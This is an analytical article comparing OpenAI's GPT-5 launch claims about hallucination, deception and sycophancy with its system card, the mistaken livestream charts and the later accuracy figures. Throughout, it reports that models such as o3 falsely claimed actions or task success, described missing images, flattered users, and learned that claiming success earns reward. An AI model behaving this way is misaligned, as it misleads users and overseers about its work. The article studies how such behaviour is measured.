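# GPT-5's launch claims on hallucination and deception compared with its system card

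## What OpenAI claimed at the launch and what a system card reports

GPT-5 is a family of language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT it replaced five older models, including GPT-4o, which gave quick conversational answers, and o3, which worked through harder problems before replying. Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million.

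OpenAI presented the new models in a livestream and in a blog post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), here called the launch post. A companion post, *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), addressed programmers. Much of the presentation concerned reliability. OpenAI said that GPT-5 made far fewer factual errors than its predecessors, misled users less often about its own work and flattered them less, and the launch post gave figures for all three claims. The longer *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which OpenAI published the same day, describes the evaluations behind those figures.

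### Several models under one name

In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" consisted of a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. The fast model answered most questions. The reasoning model handled the harder ones, and before each answer it wrote a chain of thought, which is working text that can be long. OpenAI said the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools such as web search, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". Paying users could also select the reasoning model from a menu. OpenAI continued to train the router on usage data, including when users switched models manually. Once a user reached the usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over.

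Albergotti called "model" a bit of a misnomer for this arrangement and noted as a drawback that users would now see less of how ChatGPT handled their prompts.

The system card calls the fast model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. Both have mini versions, and developers could use an even smaller "nano" version of the reasoning model. Another variant, gpt-5-thinking-pro, runs gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computation. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for that variant because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results a strong proxy.

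The launch post names the models more loosely. There, "GPT-5" can mean either model, and "when thinking" or "with thinking" marks the reasoning model. In the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models, "GPT-5" meant only the reasoning model, as OpenAI explained in the developer post, and the fast chat model was called gpt-5-chat-latest. Readers therefore have to check which model a "GPT-5" figure describes. The launch figures describe the models separately, so none of them is an error rate for the mixture that the router served to users. The launch post gives no reliability figures for the mini versions.

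GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*, and on 11 December the company removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its low-cost Go plan. OpenAI retired GPT-5 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### System cards and their vocabulary

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety evaluations at release. OpenAI keeps its cards on a separate site, *Deployment safety*, and says they cover test performance, the risks it measures and the steps it takes in response. Besides honesty and accuracy, the GPT-5 card covers requests for forbidden content, attempts to trick the models into breaking their rules, medical questions and biological weapons. It also includes work by more than 400 external testers, who spent over 5,000 hours probing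 the reasoning model for weaknesses. But OpenAI itself ran the tests that produced the hallucination, deception and sycophancy figures it used at the launch. Cards can change after release, and OpenAI added a section on chains of thought to this one in April 2026.

Language models called graders do much of the scoring in the system card. They mark another model's answers, for instance by looking up each factual claim on the web. Graders can check far more answers than people could read, but they can be wrong, so the error rates they produce measure how often a grader marked something as an error.

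A hallucination is a false factual statement that a model presents as true. In the system card, OpenAI counts hallucinations in two ways, which give very different numbers. Suppose a model writes ten answers, each with ten factual claims, and five of the hundred claims are seriously wrong. The claim-level error rate is 5%. The response-level error rate, which is the share of answers with at least one major error, is 50% if the five errors are in different answers and 10% if they are all in one.

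In the system card, OpenAI defined deception more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as an answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Reporting the run of a program that the model never ran is deception, while getting the date of a battle wrong is hallucination. The definition does not mention intent. In the launch post, OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. Reasoning models are rewarded for successful work, and a model may learn that claiming success, or sounding surer than it should, also earns the reward.

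Hallucination and deception overlap. If a user asks about a picture that never uploaded and the model describes it anyway, the description is a hallucination because it is false, and it also implies that the model saw the picture. OpenAI classifies this case as deception, but writes in the same part of the system card that earlier models "would hallucinate answers" when an input was missing.

Sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with the user too much. According to its release notes, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o on 29 April 2025 because the model had become too agreeable.

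### The claims

OpenAI made its broadest claim in the livestream. A transcript of The Sun's *LIVE* (2025), a rebroadcast of the event, identifies the speaker only as Max, head of the team for post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. Max said that factual accuracy had been a priority, especially on open-ended or complex questions, and that OpenAI had built new evaluations to track it. Max then called GPT-5 "by far our most reliable, most factual model ever", and a second transcript, Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, has the same words. Max gave no number and compared GPT-5 only with OpenAI's own models. A few sentences earlier, Max had described "the most reliable and accurate model in the world" as something the team had worked towards.

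Later in the stream Sachi, who led safety training, said that GPT-5 was "significantly less deceptive than o3 and o4-mini" (o4-mini is a smaller reasoning model). Sachi described deception as misrepresenting actions or lying about whether a task had succeeded. The spoken remarks again included no figure, and a chart in the stream showed an incorrect one. In the launch post, OpenAI compared GPT-5's deception only with o3's.

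In its launch post, OpenAI compared GPT-5 with earlier models on anonymized prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search on. GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. With thinking, they were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one. Both figures are relative reductions, and the post does not give the share of responses that still had an error.

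OpenAI also claimed in the post that the reasoning model produced about six times fewer hallucinations than o3 on open-ended questions from two public test sets, LongFact and FActScore. The LongFact questions call for detailed answers about particular objects or broad concepts, and the FActScore questions call for biographies of notable people. In the developer post, OpenAI reported about 80% fewer factual errors than o3 on the same question sets, this time with search switched off.

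The launch post and the developer post, published on the same day, each claim an improvement of "about 80%" over o3, and the two figures are easy to confuse. The launch post's figure is based on whole answers to everyday prompts with search on, while the developer post's is based on individual claims in answers to test questions with search off.

OpenAI's first evidence on honesty came from an experiment with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about images. It removed every image from the prompts and put the questions to both reasoning models. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI also wrote in the post that GPT-5 with thinking was less deceptive than o3 "across the board" in tests with impossible coding tasks and missing images or other inputs. In a large set of conversations representative of production traffic, OpenAI reported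 that the rate of deception fell from 4.8% of responses for o3 to 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses.

OpenAI claimed that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI designed the test prompts to draw out sycophantic answers, so neither number is a rate for ordinary conversation.

OpenAI also said that GPT-5 pro made 22% fewer major errors than the standard reasoning model when outside experts compared the two on more than 1,000 "economically valuable" prompts.

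The launch post includes caveats, most of them short. After the 2.1% figure, OpenAI wrote that "more work remains to be done" and that its research on factuality and honesty was continuing. It acknowledged that making a model less sycophantic can make users less satisfied. It also said that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional, and in the developer post it advised checking GPT-5's work when the stakes are high. OpenAI referred readers to the system card for test details twice in these passages, once after the public question sets and once after the deception results. It gave no such reference beside the 45% and 80% figures for everyday use or the sycophancy figure.

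### The models OpenAI chose for comparison

Nearly every number above is a comparison with an older OpenAI model, so the choice of older model matters. The system card treats each new model as the successor to a particular old one, comparing gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking with o3 "to understand the progression of safety". These pairings are reasonable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* similarly described the new system as an improved version of GPT-4o alongside a reasoning model like o3. OpenAI tested the latest versions of the older models and warned that their values might differ slightly from those it published when the models launched.

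Still, o3 was a favourable baseline for GPT-5, because OpenAI was measuring weaknesses o3 was known to have. The GPT-5 system card reports that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, reported tasks as complete when they were not, or invented past experiences. In OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, o3 hallucinated on 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. Some of the later improvement may therefore be a return to what OpenAI's earlier models had already achieved.

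The table sets out the main claims with the evaluation behind each.

| Claim | Where OpenAI made it | Models compared | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "By far our most reliable, most factual model ever" | Livestream | GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier models | None by name; Max mentioned new factuality tests |
| "Significantly less deceptive" | Livestream | GPT-5 and o3, o4-mini | None by name |
| About 45% fewer answers with a factual error | Launch post | gpt-5-main and GPT-4o | Prompts representing production traffic, search on |
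| About 80% fewer answers with a factual error | Launch post | gpt-5-thinking and o3 | Prompts representing production traffic, search on |
| About six times fewer hallucinations on open-ended questions | Launch post | gpt-5-thinking and o3 | LongFact and FActScore |
| About 80% fewer factual errors | Developer post | gpt-5-thinking and o3 | LongFact and FActScore, search off |
| Confident answers about missing images down from 86.7% to 9% | Launch post | gpt-5-thinking and o3 | CharXiv with the images removed |
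| Less deceptive "across the board" | Launch post | gpt-5-thinking and o3 | Impossible coding tasks and missing inputs |
| Deception down from 4.8% to 2.1% of responses | Launch post | gpt-5-thinking and o3 | Automated monitor reading chains of thought from production traffic |
| Sycophantic replies down from 14.5% to under 6% | Launch post | GPT-5 and GPT-4o | Fixed prompts likely to draw out sycophancy |

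## The mistaken charts in the livestream

Two bar charts in OpenAI's livestream did not match their own labels. The coding chart exaggerated GPT-5's lead over o3 because one bar was drawn incorrectly, though the numbers were right. In the deception chart, the bars were correct, but a wrong number made GPT-5 look worse than it had been in testing. Press and social media mostly treated the two errors as one blunder, but only the first favored GPT-5, which matters in judging whether OpenAI meant to mislead.

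### The coding chart

The first chart appeared about five minutes into the stream and showed scores on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench project describes this test as 500 programming tasks that human annotators checked in collaboration with OpenAI. In each task, the model receives a code repository and a description of a problem, and must write a patch that solves it. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

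GPT-5's bar had two segments. According to the image description in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), the lower one showed 52.8% for GPT-5 without thinking, and the upper one raised the total to 74.9% with thinking. o3 had a single bar labeled 69.1%, and GPT-4o had one labeled 30.8%. FlowingData, a data visualization site, pointed out that the o3 and GPT-4o bars were the same height, although o3's should have been more than twice as tall. GPT-5's 52.8% segment was also taller than o3's 69.1% bar.

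One bar drawn at the wrong height is enough to explain all of this. Landymore's *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* described the 52.8% segment as nearly twice as tall as o3's bar. Viewers would see roughly that if o3's bar had GPT-4o's height and everything else was to scale, since 52.8 is 1.7 times GPT-4o's 30.8. Users of the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a thread that the site frontpage copied, also guessed that someone had duplicated the GPT-4o bar, changed the number and forgotten to stretch it.

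The bar for GPT-5 with thinking was about 2.4 times as tall as o3's, though its score was only 5.8 percentage points higher. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* described the impression as one of "total dominance". The bars also hid the fact that GPT-5 without thinking scored 16.3 points below o3.

### The deception chart

The second chart appeared about half an hour into the stream, on a slide comparing deception rates. Under "coding deception", GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% and o3's was labeled 47.4%, yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall. PC Gamer noted that the two bars for the CharXiv test on the same slide did match their labels in height.

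The corrected chart on OpenAI's website gives GPT-5 a coding deception rate of 16.5%, about a third of o3's 47.4%. The livestream chart drew GPT-5's bar at the correct height, about a third of o3's, but labeled it with the wrong number. The system card reports the same results, rounded to 0.17 and 0.47, from tests with coding tasks that the model could not complete.

This error made GPT-5 look worse than it was. The label showed it deceiving slightly more often than o3, but its measured rate was about 65% lower. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* wrongly said that the charts made the model look better at avoiding deception than it was. The label also contradicted OpenAI's "across the board" claim in the launch post.

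It is unclear how 16.5 became 50.0. Hacker News users suggested that someone had typed 50 instead of 15, or 50.0 instead of 5.0, but the correct figure was 16.5. Another user objected that nobody should be typing labels at all, since ordinary charting software generates both the bar and its label from the data. Someone probably made or edited the labels and bars separately, which allows either to be wrong when the other is right.

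### Mockery and apologies

The AI researcher Ege Erdil posted a screenshot of the coding chart and ranked it "among the worst chart crimes of the century", Landymore reported. timkellogg.me posted the coding chart and, an hour later, the deception chart with the comment "really killing these charts today". A parody website called Vibechart also appeared, and the Hacker News thread about it spent 14 hours on the Hacker News front page.

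Many of the jokes relied on the idea that GPT-5 had made the charts. The Verge's *OpenAI gets caught vibe graphing* said it was unclear whether it had, and no evidence that it did has come out. One Hacker News user gave GPT-5 the deception chart and hinted that it contained a mistake. The model identified the right pair of bars but said o3's was shorter, when it was plainly taller.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the coding chart a "mega chart screwup" on X the same day. A member of OpenAI's marketing staff apologized for an "unintentional chart crime".

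Altman gave a fuller answer the next day in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. In the reply quoted by Tech.co, he said that the numbers had been accurate but "we screwed up the bar charts in the livestream overnight", and that on another slide the numbers were wrong. His account matches the two charts. He explained that "people were working late and were very tired" and that much of a livestream comes together in its last hours. The news report *Sam Altman addresses ‘bumpy’ GPT-5 rollout* said that he did not answer questions about the chart in the session, so his reply may have come after most of the others.

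Landymore and PC Gamer both found that OpenAI had left the original charts in the video, and PC Gamer took this as a sign that the company was not very bothered.

### Whether the launch post was wrong too

Accounts differ on whether the launch post originally had the same errors. The staff apology said the charts had been fixed. Tech.co wrote that OpenAI had edited the post to correct them, Landymore wrote much the same, and timkellogg.me wrote of the coding chart on launch day that "they corrected this already". But Altman said the post and the system card were accurate, according to VentureBeat. *Sam Altman addresses ‘bumpy’ GPT-5 rollout* also reported that others had found the post's charts correct.

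None of these reports describes a wrong chart in the post itself. The screenshot that Landymore reproduced and the deception chart on the Vibechart site both came from the livestream. In the Hacker News thread, one user pointed out that the post had versions of both charts with more plausible numbers and bars, though another called the post's charts "fixed". The post's wording also does not support the theory that it first contained the error. An early copy already includes OpenAI's claim about impossible coding tasks, which would be false if the rate were 50.0%.

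There is no good evidence that the post ever had the wrong charts, but the talk of fixes makes it hard to rule out. If it did, OpenAI seems to have replaced them quickly. The correct deception figure, 17%, was also available in the system card, where a Hacker News user found it and suggested that the slide should have shown it.

The current version of a launch post may differ from what was first published. OpenAI has continued to edit such posts, and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that it changed several results in its GPT-6 Astra announcement within about a day of publishing it.

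### The 23 missing tasks

A separate argument soon began about the coding score itself. OpenAI had left out 23 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI now says in the launch post that all its runs use "a fixed subset of n=477 verified tasks". The early copy of the post lacks this note, and both PC Gamer and Miah (2025), in *AI Ethics*, describe it as a later addition, which Miah dates to about a week after the launch.

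The omission drew attention because GPT-5's lead was small. Anthropic, a rival developer, had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.4 points below GPT-5, or about two tasks in 500. By 11 August people on X were asking what the missing problems were, and PC Gamer reported that Elon Musk had noticed the question.

In the developer post, OpenAI names all 23 tasks, seven of which come from the plotting library Matplotlib. It explains that the tasks' solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", so even a correct patch might have failed there.

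GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means it solved about 357. If the 23 missing tasks count as failures, its score falls to about 71.5% (71.4% in Miah's calculation), below that of Opus 4.1. Miah argues that they should count as failures, as blank answers would in any other test. But that comparison is poor if the testing equipment was at fault, and counting every missing task as a failure gives the lowest possible score. If GPT-5 had solved all 23, it would have scored about 76%. It needed to solve 16 of them to stay ahead of Opus 4.1, a rate slightly below its success rate on the other tasks. The lead was therefore too small to establish on 477 tasks, and 71.5% is no better than 74.9% as an estimate of what GPT-5 would have scored on all 500.

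Counting the missing tasks as failures hardly changes the chart's comparison with o3. o3 drops from 69.1% to about 65.9%, and GPT-5's lead narrows from 5.8 points to 5.5. OpenAI says it used the same subset for every run, and Miah accepts that comparison as valid. A difference in prompting, described in the developer post, may matter more. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and says the same prompt did not help o3.

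Leaving out tasks that will not run was also "fairly common practice" among developers, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for its later releases. Epoch AI leaves out 16, usually because a test needs network access or software versions clash.

An outside run gives OpenAI's result some support. Vals AI, a model-testing company, ranked GPT-5 first on its version of the 500-task benchmark, 3.8% ahead of the field. It named Claude Sonnet 4 as the previous best, so its result does not show whether GPT-5 beats Opus 4.1. OpenAI later stopped using the benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, and so must have seen them in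 training. A two-task lead on such a test would not have meant much even with all 500 tasks included.

### The charge of deliberate misleading

Miah makes the fullest case against OpenAI. Miah allows that a few of the charts may have been honest mistakes, but sees the 477-task subset as part of a systematic effort to manage perceptions of the model. Miah also cites OpenAI's addition of the same note to its older post about o3, which looks like an attempt to cover its tracks.

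That last point may count in OpenAI's favor. OpenAI had reported the same 69.1% for o3 at that model's launch, four months before GPT-5's. If the added note is true, the company was already using the subset then, so it could hardly have chosen the subset to beat a score that Anthropic published in August. The remaining complaint, about disclosure, is fair. Readers of the launch post saw a score under the name of a 500-task benchmark and learned only later that 23 tasks were missing.

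The charts are weak evidence of intent. A company that wanted to flatter its model would not label it as more deceptive than its predecessor on a slide meant to show the reverse. The deception chart's bars were correct, and the coding chart showed the true numbers above its bars. The bars in both charts did favour GPT-5, and a suspicious viewer could argue that people remember the bars. But haste explains both mistakes with fewer assumptions, and it agrees with Altman's account, though he has the most reason to prefer it.

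The mistakes reflect badly on OpenAI's checking. Nobody caught that the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%, in the main presentation of a product whose selling point was reliability. But OpenAI made the slides after the tests had produced their numbers, and an error in drawing a bar is not evidence of an error in measuring a rate. Correcting the label does not make the measurement sound, either. The 16.5% figure is only as good as the coding tasks OpenAI chose and its method for deciding which answers were deceptive.

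## Factual errors in everyday ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's claims of about 45% and 80% fewer answers with a factual error come from one test in the system card. The test measured two error rates for each model, one for individual claims and one for whole answers. In the launch post, OpenAI used the rate for whole answers, which showed the larger improvement. Both rates fell, and fell substantially for the reasoning model, but the size of the improvement depends on which rate is used and how much each model wrote.

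### How the test worked

OpenAI gave the models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search on, as it is in ChatGPT by default. A grader with web access picked out the factual claims in each answer and marked any errors as minor or major.

The claim-level rate counts both minor and major errors, while the response-level rate counts only answers with at least one major error. An answer that gets a treaty's date wrong by one day, for example, might raise the claim-level rate but not the response-level rate.

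The models could look facts up, so the test measures each model together with its search tool. The results do not apply to requests made without search, and OpenAI notes in the card that many API requests do not use it.

OpenAI's account of the test omits the number of prompts, the model used as the grader, the dividing line between minor and major errors, and any margins of error. The number of prompts is probably the least important omission, since even with 200 answers from each model, gaps this wide would be unlikely to arise by chance. The missing definition of "major" matters more because both headline figures depend on it.

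### The check on the grader

To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge whether the claims the grader had extracted were correct. They agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed, and took this as a reason to trust the grader.

That is plausible, because a human checker with limited time may accept a false claim that sounds right, while a model can run a search for every claim. But OpenAI was judging its own tool, and it does not report how many disagreements it inspected or how often the people were right.

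The 75% agreement is also odd given that the grader found errors in no more than 12.9% of any model's claims. If people had judged an ordinary sample of those claims and disputed every error the grader found, that would explain about 13 points of the 25-point disagreement. The other 12 points would have to be claims that people thought were wrong and the grader passed, which would be surprising if the grader catches more errors than people do. More likely, OpenAI checked a sample with an unusually high share of suspected errors. In that case, the 75% is not the grader's accuracy on ordinary claims and can't be used to calculate a margin of error for the published rates.

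Grading mistakes distort the comparison between models less than the rates themselves, provided the grader makes them about equally often for each model. For example, if the grader wrongly flagged two true claims in every hundred, correcting for that would lower o3's claim-level rate from 12.7% to 10.7% and gpt-5-thinking's from 4.5% to 2.5%. The reduction from o3 to gpt-5-thinking would then be 77% instead of 65%, so these mistakes would have understated GPT-5's improvement.

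Grading mistakes that favor one model over another would be more serious. A grader that relied on the same web pages as the model would pass any error the model had copied from them, and a model that followed its sources more closely would benefit. OpenAI does not describe any check for this.

### Two rates and the launch post's choice

The card's text gives only the percentage reductions. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the underlying rates and the average number of correct claims per answer.

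| Measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Change | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a minor or major error | 12.9% | 9.6% | 26% lower | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% lower |
| Answers with at least one major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 44% lower | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% lower |
| Correct claims per answer | 6.8 | 5.9 | 13% lower | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6% lower |

The launch post's "~45%" and "~80%" are the response-level reductions of 44% and 78%, rounded up. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five gives the same numbers, so OpenAI was not necessarily exaggerating, though the rounding favored it both times. Rounded the same way, the claim-level reductions would have been 25% and 65%.

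There is a good case for the response-level rate, because people read whole answers and one serious mistake can spoil an otherwise correct one. But in the card, OpenAI defines "hallucination rate" as the claim-level figure, while in the launch post it introduces the 45% and 80% by writing that GPT-5 is "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than earlier models. A reader who applied the card's definition to the post would expect 26% and 65%.

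About 21 in 100 GPT-4o answers had a major error, compared with about 12 in 100 for gpt-5-main. The rate was 22 in 100 for o3 and about 5 in 100 for gpt-5-thinking. Since gpt-5-main, the fast model, answered most questions in ChatGPT, most users were likely to see the smaller of the two advertised improvements.

The choice of o3 as the baseline made little difference to the 80% claim. o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same error rates in this test, even though only o3 is a reasoning model. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-thinking still had 77% fewer answers with a major error.

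### The effect of shorter answers

An answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. GPT-5's answers contained fewer correct claims than those of the older models, so some of the response-level improvement could come from making fewer claims.

The chart has enough information to estimate the number of wrong claims per answer. In GPT-4o's answers, 12.9% of claims were wrong, so 87.1% were right. If 6.8 correct claims make up 87.1% of an average answer, the answer has about 7.81 claims, of which about 1.01 are wrong. For an error rate *e* and *c* correct claims per answer, the number of wrong claims is *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

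By the same calculation, gpt-5-main makes about 0.63 wrong claims per answer, 38% fewer than GPT-4o. gpt-5-thinking makes about 0.34, which is 70% fewer than o3's roughly 1.12. Both reductions lie between the reductions measured per claim and per response.

These numbers are approximate because they come from dividing averages. They would be exact, apart from rounding, if OpenAI pooled all the claims before calculating the error rate and counted each one as either right or wrong. If it instead averaged the error rates of individual answers, long and short answers would carry equal weight and the true numbers could differ somewhat.

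Answer length mattered more for the fast model, gpt-5-main. If it had made as many claims per answer as GPT-4o at its own error rate, it would have made about 0.75 wrong claims per answer instead of 0.63, so about a third of its improvement on this measure came from making fewer claims. For gpt-5-thinking, the equivalent figure is 0.40 instead of 0.34, and shorter answers account for only about 7% of the improvement.

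GPT-4o made about seven correct claims for each wrong one, gpt-5-main about nine and gpt-5-thinking about 21. The newer models' answers were also shorter, and the average gpt-5-main answer had 0.9 fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's and about 0.4 fewer wrong ones. The test doesn't measure completeness, so it is unclear whether the missing correct claims were padding or facts that users needed. If users needed them, part of the gain in accuracy came with a loss of useful information.

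Answer length explains only part of the gap between the two published reductions. Wrong claims per answer fell by 38% and 70%, but answers with a major error fell by 44% and 78%. The rest of the gap is probably because a smaller share of GPT-5's errors were major, or because its errors were more concentrated in a few bad answers. The published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

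OpenAI's launch post omitted the word "major" and said responses were less likely to contain "a factual error", which an ordinary reader would take to include minor ones. OpenAI published no rate for answers with an error of any kind. For gpt-5-thinking, that rate must be at least 4.8%, the share of answers with a major error, and no more than about 34%, because answers contained an average of 0.34 wrong claims. For gpt-5-main, it is between 11.6% and about 63%.

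Those ranges are wide. If wrong claims were scattered at random, for example, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers would contain at least one, compared with 67% of o3's. For gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, the shares would be 47% and 63%. These are reductions of 57% and 27%, well short of the launch post's 80% and 45%. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that misunderstands a question tends to get several things wrong at once, and clustering would lower all four shares. The example therefore does not refute the launch post's claim, but the figures support that claim only for major errors.

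### How the two rates get confused

The chart's vertical axis is labelled "Hallucination Rate" for both groups of bars, but in the card's text OpenAI uses that term only for claims. Readers can easily match a reduction from the text with the wrong bars. The 26% reduction, for instance, is the drop in the claim-level rate from 12.9% to 9.6%. A report could mistakenly pair it with the response-level rates, which fell from 20.6% to 11.6%, a 44% reduction.

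The mistake is harder to notice with gpt-5-thinking because its two rates, 4.5% and 4.8%, are almost equal. The launch post also uses 4.8% for a different measure, o3's rate of deception in ChatGPT conversations.

Similar mix-ups followed later releases. Samaa TV reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in December 2025, had an "average hallucination rate" of 10.9%, down from 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The 12.7% is almost certainly the share of answers without web search that contained an error, because OpenAI's launch figures put the error-free share of such answers at 87.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The 10.9% is not comparable to gpt-5-thinking's claim-level 4.5%, because the two rates measure different things under different conditions. Comparing them would make the newer model look more than twice as inaccurate.

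A subtler mistake is to treat a drop in the number of answers containing errors as an equal drop in the number of errors. Van Weelie (2026) opens *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* with "about 68% fewer factual errors", but later correctly says that answers containing at least one factual error were about 68% less common. The number of errors could have fallen by more or less than 68%, depending on how many the remaining inaccurate answers contained.

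### OpenAI's later accuracy claims

OpenAI has made several claims of this type since August 2025, using different metrics. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that answers with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. This was again a response-level figure with search on, but OpenAI presented it more carefully than in the GPT-5 post. It added that the models used to detect errors could make errors themselves, and that claim-level rates are "far lower than response-level error rates" because most answers contain many claims. It also reported that 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers were free of errors, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Without search, the share rose only from 87.3% to 88.0%.

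OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, makes a much more modest claim about the same model. Based on the same kind of test, it describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with (or slightly better)" compared with its predecessors. Both descriptions can be fair, because a fall from 8.8% to 6.1% of answers is a 30% reduction but also a difference of fewer than three answers in a hundred.

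Part of that improvement may have only reversed a decline after GPT-5. According to the AI news site aigazine, the new card reports major errors in 7.3% of answers from GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% from GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% from GPT-5.2 Thinking. On those figures, GPT-5.2 had about 34% fewer answers with major errors than GPT-5.1, but only about 21% fewer than GPT-5. aigazine is a secondary source, but its 8.8% matches the 91.2% of answers "without errors" in OpenAI's launch post. The match also suggests that the post meant "without major errors", a qualifier OpenAI had also left out in August.

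The figures for GPT-5 Thinking are harder to reconcile with the earlier test. In August 2025 OpenAI reported errors in 4.5% of the model's claims and major errors in 4.8% of its answers. According to aigazine, the December card gives 1.1% and 7.3%, a fall of three quarters in the first rate and a rise of half in the second. The new rates are compatible only if the average answer had at least 6.6 claims, and an average that low would require every wrong claim to be a major error in a separate answer. Either the answers had become much longer or, more likely, OpenAI had changed its prompts or what the grader counted as an error. Error rates from different cards therefore do not reliably show progress, even for the same model.

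For its 2026 launches, OpenAI switched to harder prompts. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), a March announcement about ChatGPT's fast model, reported lower "hallucination rates" on two internal tests. One covered high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and the other used conversations in which users had reported factual errors. The reductions were 26.8% and 22.5% with web search, and smaller without it. The announcement does not specify whether the rates are per claim or per answer.

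OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published two days after the GPT-5.3 Instant post, included no hallucination results among its baseline safety evaluations. The GPT-5.4 launch post gave both claim-level and response-level results. On prompts where users had flagged errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors. For GPT-5, the response-level reduction had been the larger of the two.

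Longer answers could explain the reversal. On a set of health questions, GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters, 24% more than GPT-5.2's 2,676, according to the GPT-5.4 card. If the number of claims grew by the same proportion, a 33% lower error rate per claim would leave about 17% fewer wrong claims per answer, close to the 18% OpenAI reported. The two tests used different questions, so the close match may be luck, but the direction is as expected.

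The gap seems to have widened with GPT-5.5. The newsletter writer karozieminski, citing that model's system card, reports that its individual claims were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but the chance of an answer containing any mistake fell by only 3%. karozieminski attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 putting more names, dates and other specifics into each answer.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) went back to reporting errors only by claim. It reports 52.5% fewer "hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. These figures could mean a drop in the number of wrong claims or in the share of claims that were wrong. The difference matters because the same post advertises "tighter" answers, and shorter answers would contain fewer wrong claims even if each claim were as likely to be wrong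 as before.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch post for the next family of models, gives no factual-error rate in its results tables. OpenAI claimed a reduction in factual errors in August, when it updated GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, and made the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users. IT Brief New Zealand reported that answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The prompts covered finance, medicine and law. OpenAI was again counting whole answers that contained errors. It compared the updated Sol with an older fast model, so the 68% does not measure the effect of the update.

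| Launch | Models compared | Prompts | What the figure counts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | gpt-5-main and GPT-4o; gpt-5-thinking and o3 | Representative ChatGPT prompts | Answers with a major error | About 45%; about 80% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking | ChatGPT queries | Answers with errors | 30% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant and earlier models | High-stakes subjects; conversations with user-flagged errors | Not specified | 26.8%; 22.5% (with search) |
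| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | Prompts with user-flagged errors | False claims; answers with any error | 33%; 18% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes subjects; conversations with user-flagged errors | Wrong claims | 52.5%; 37.3% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, each with GPT-5.5 Instant | Finance, medicine and law | Answers with at least one error | 68%; 62% |

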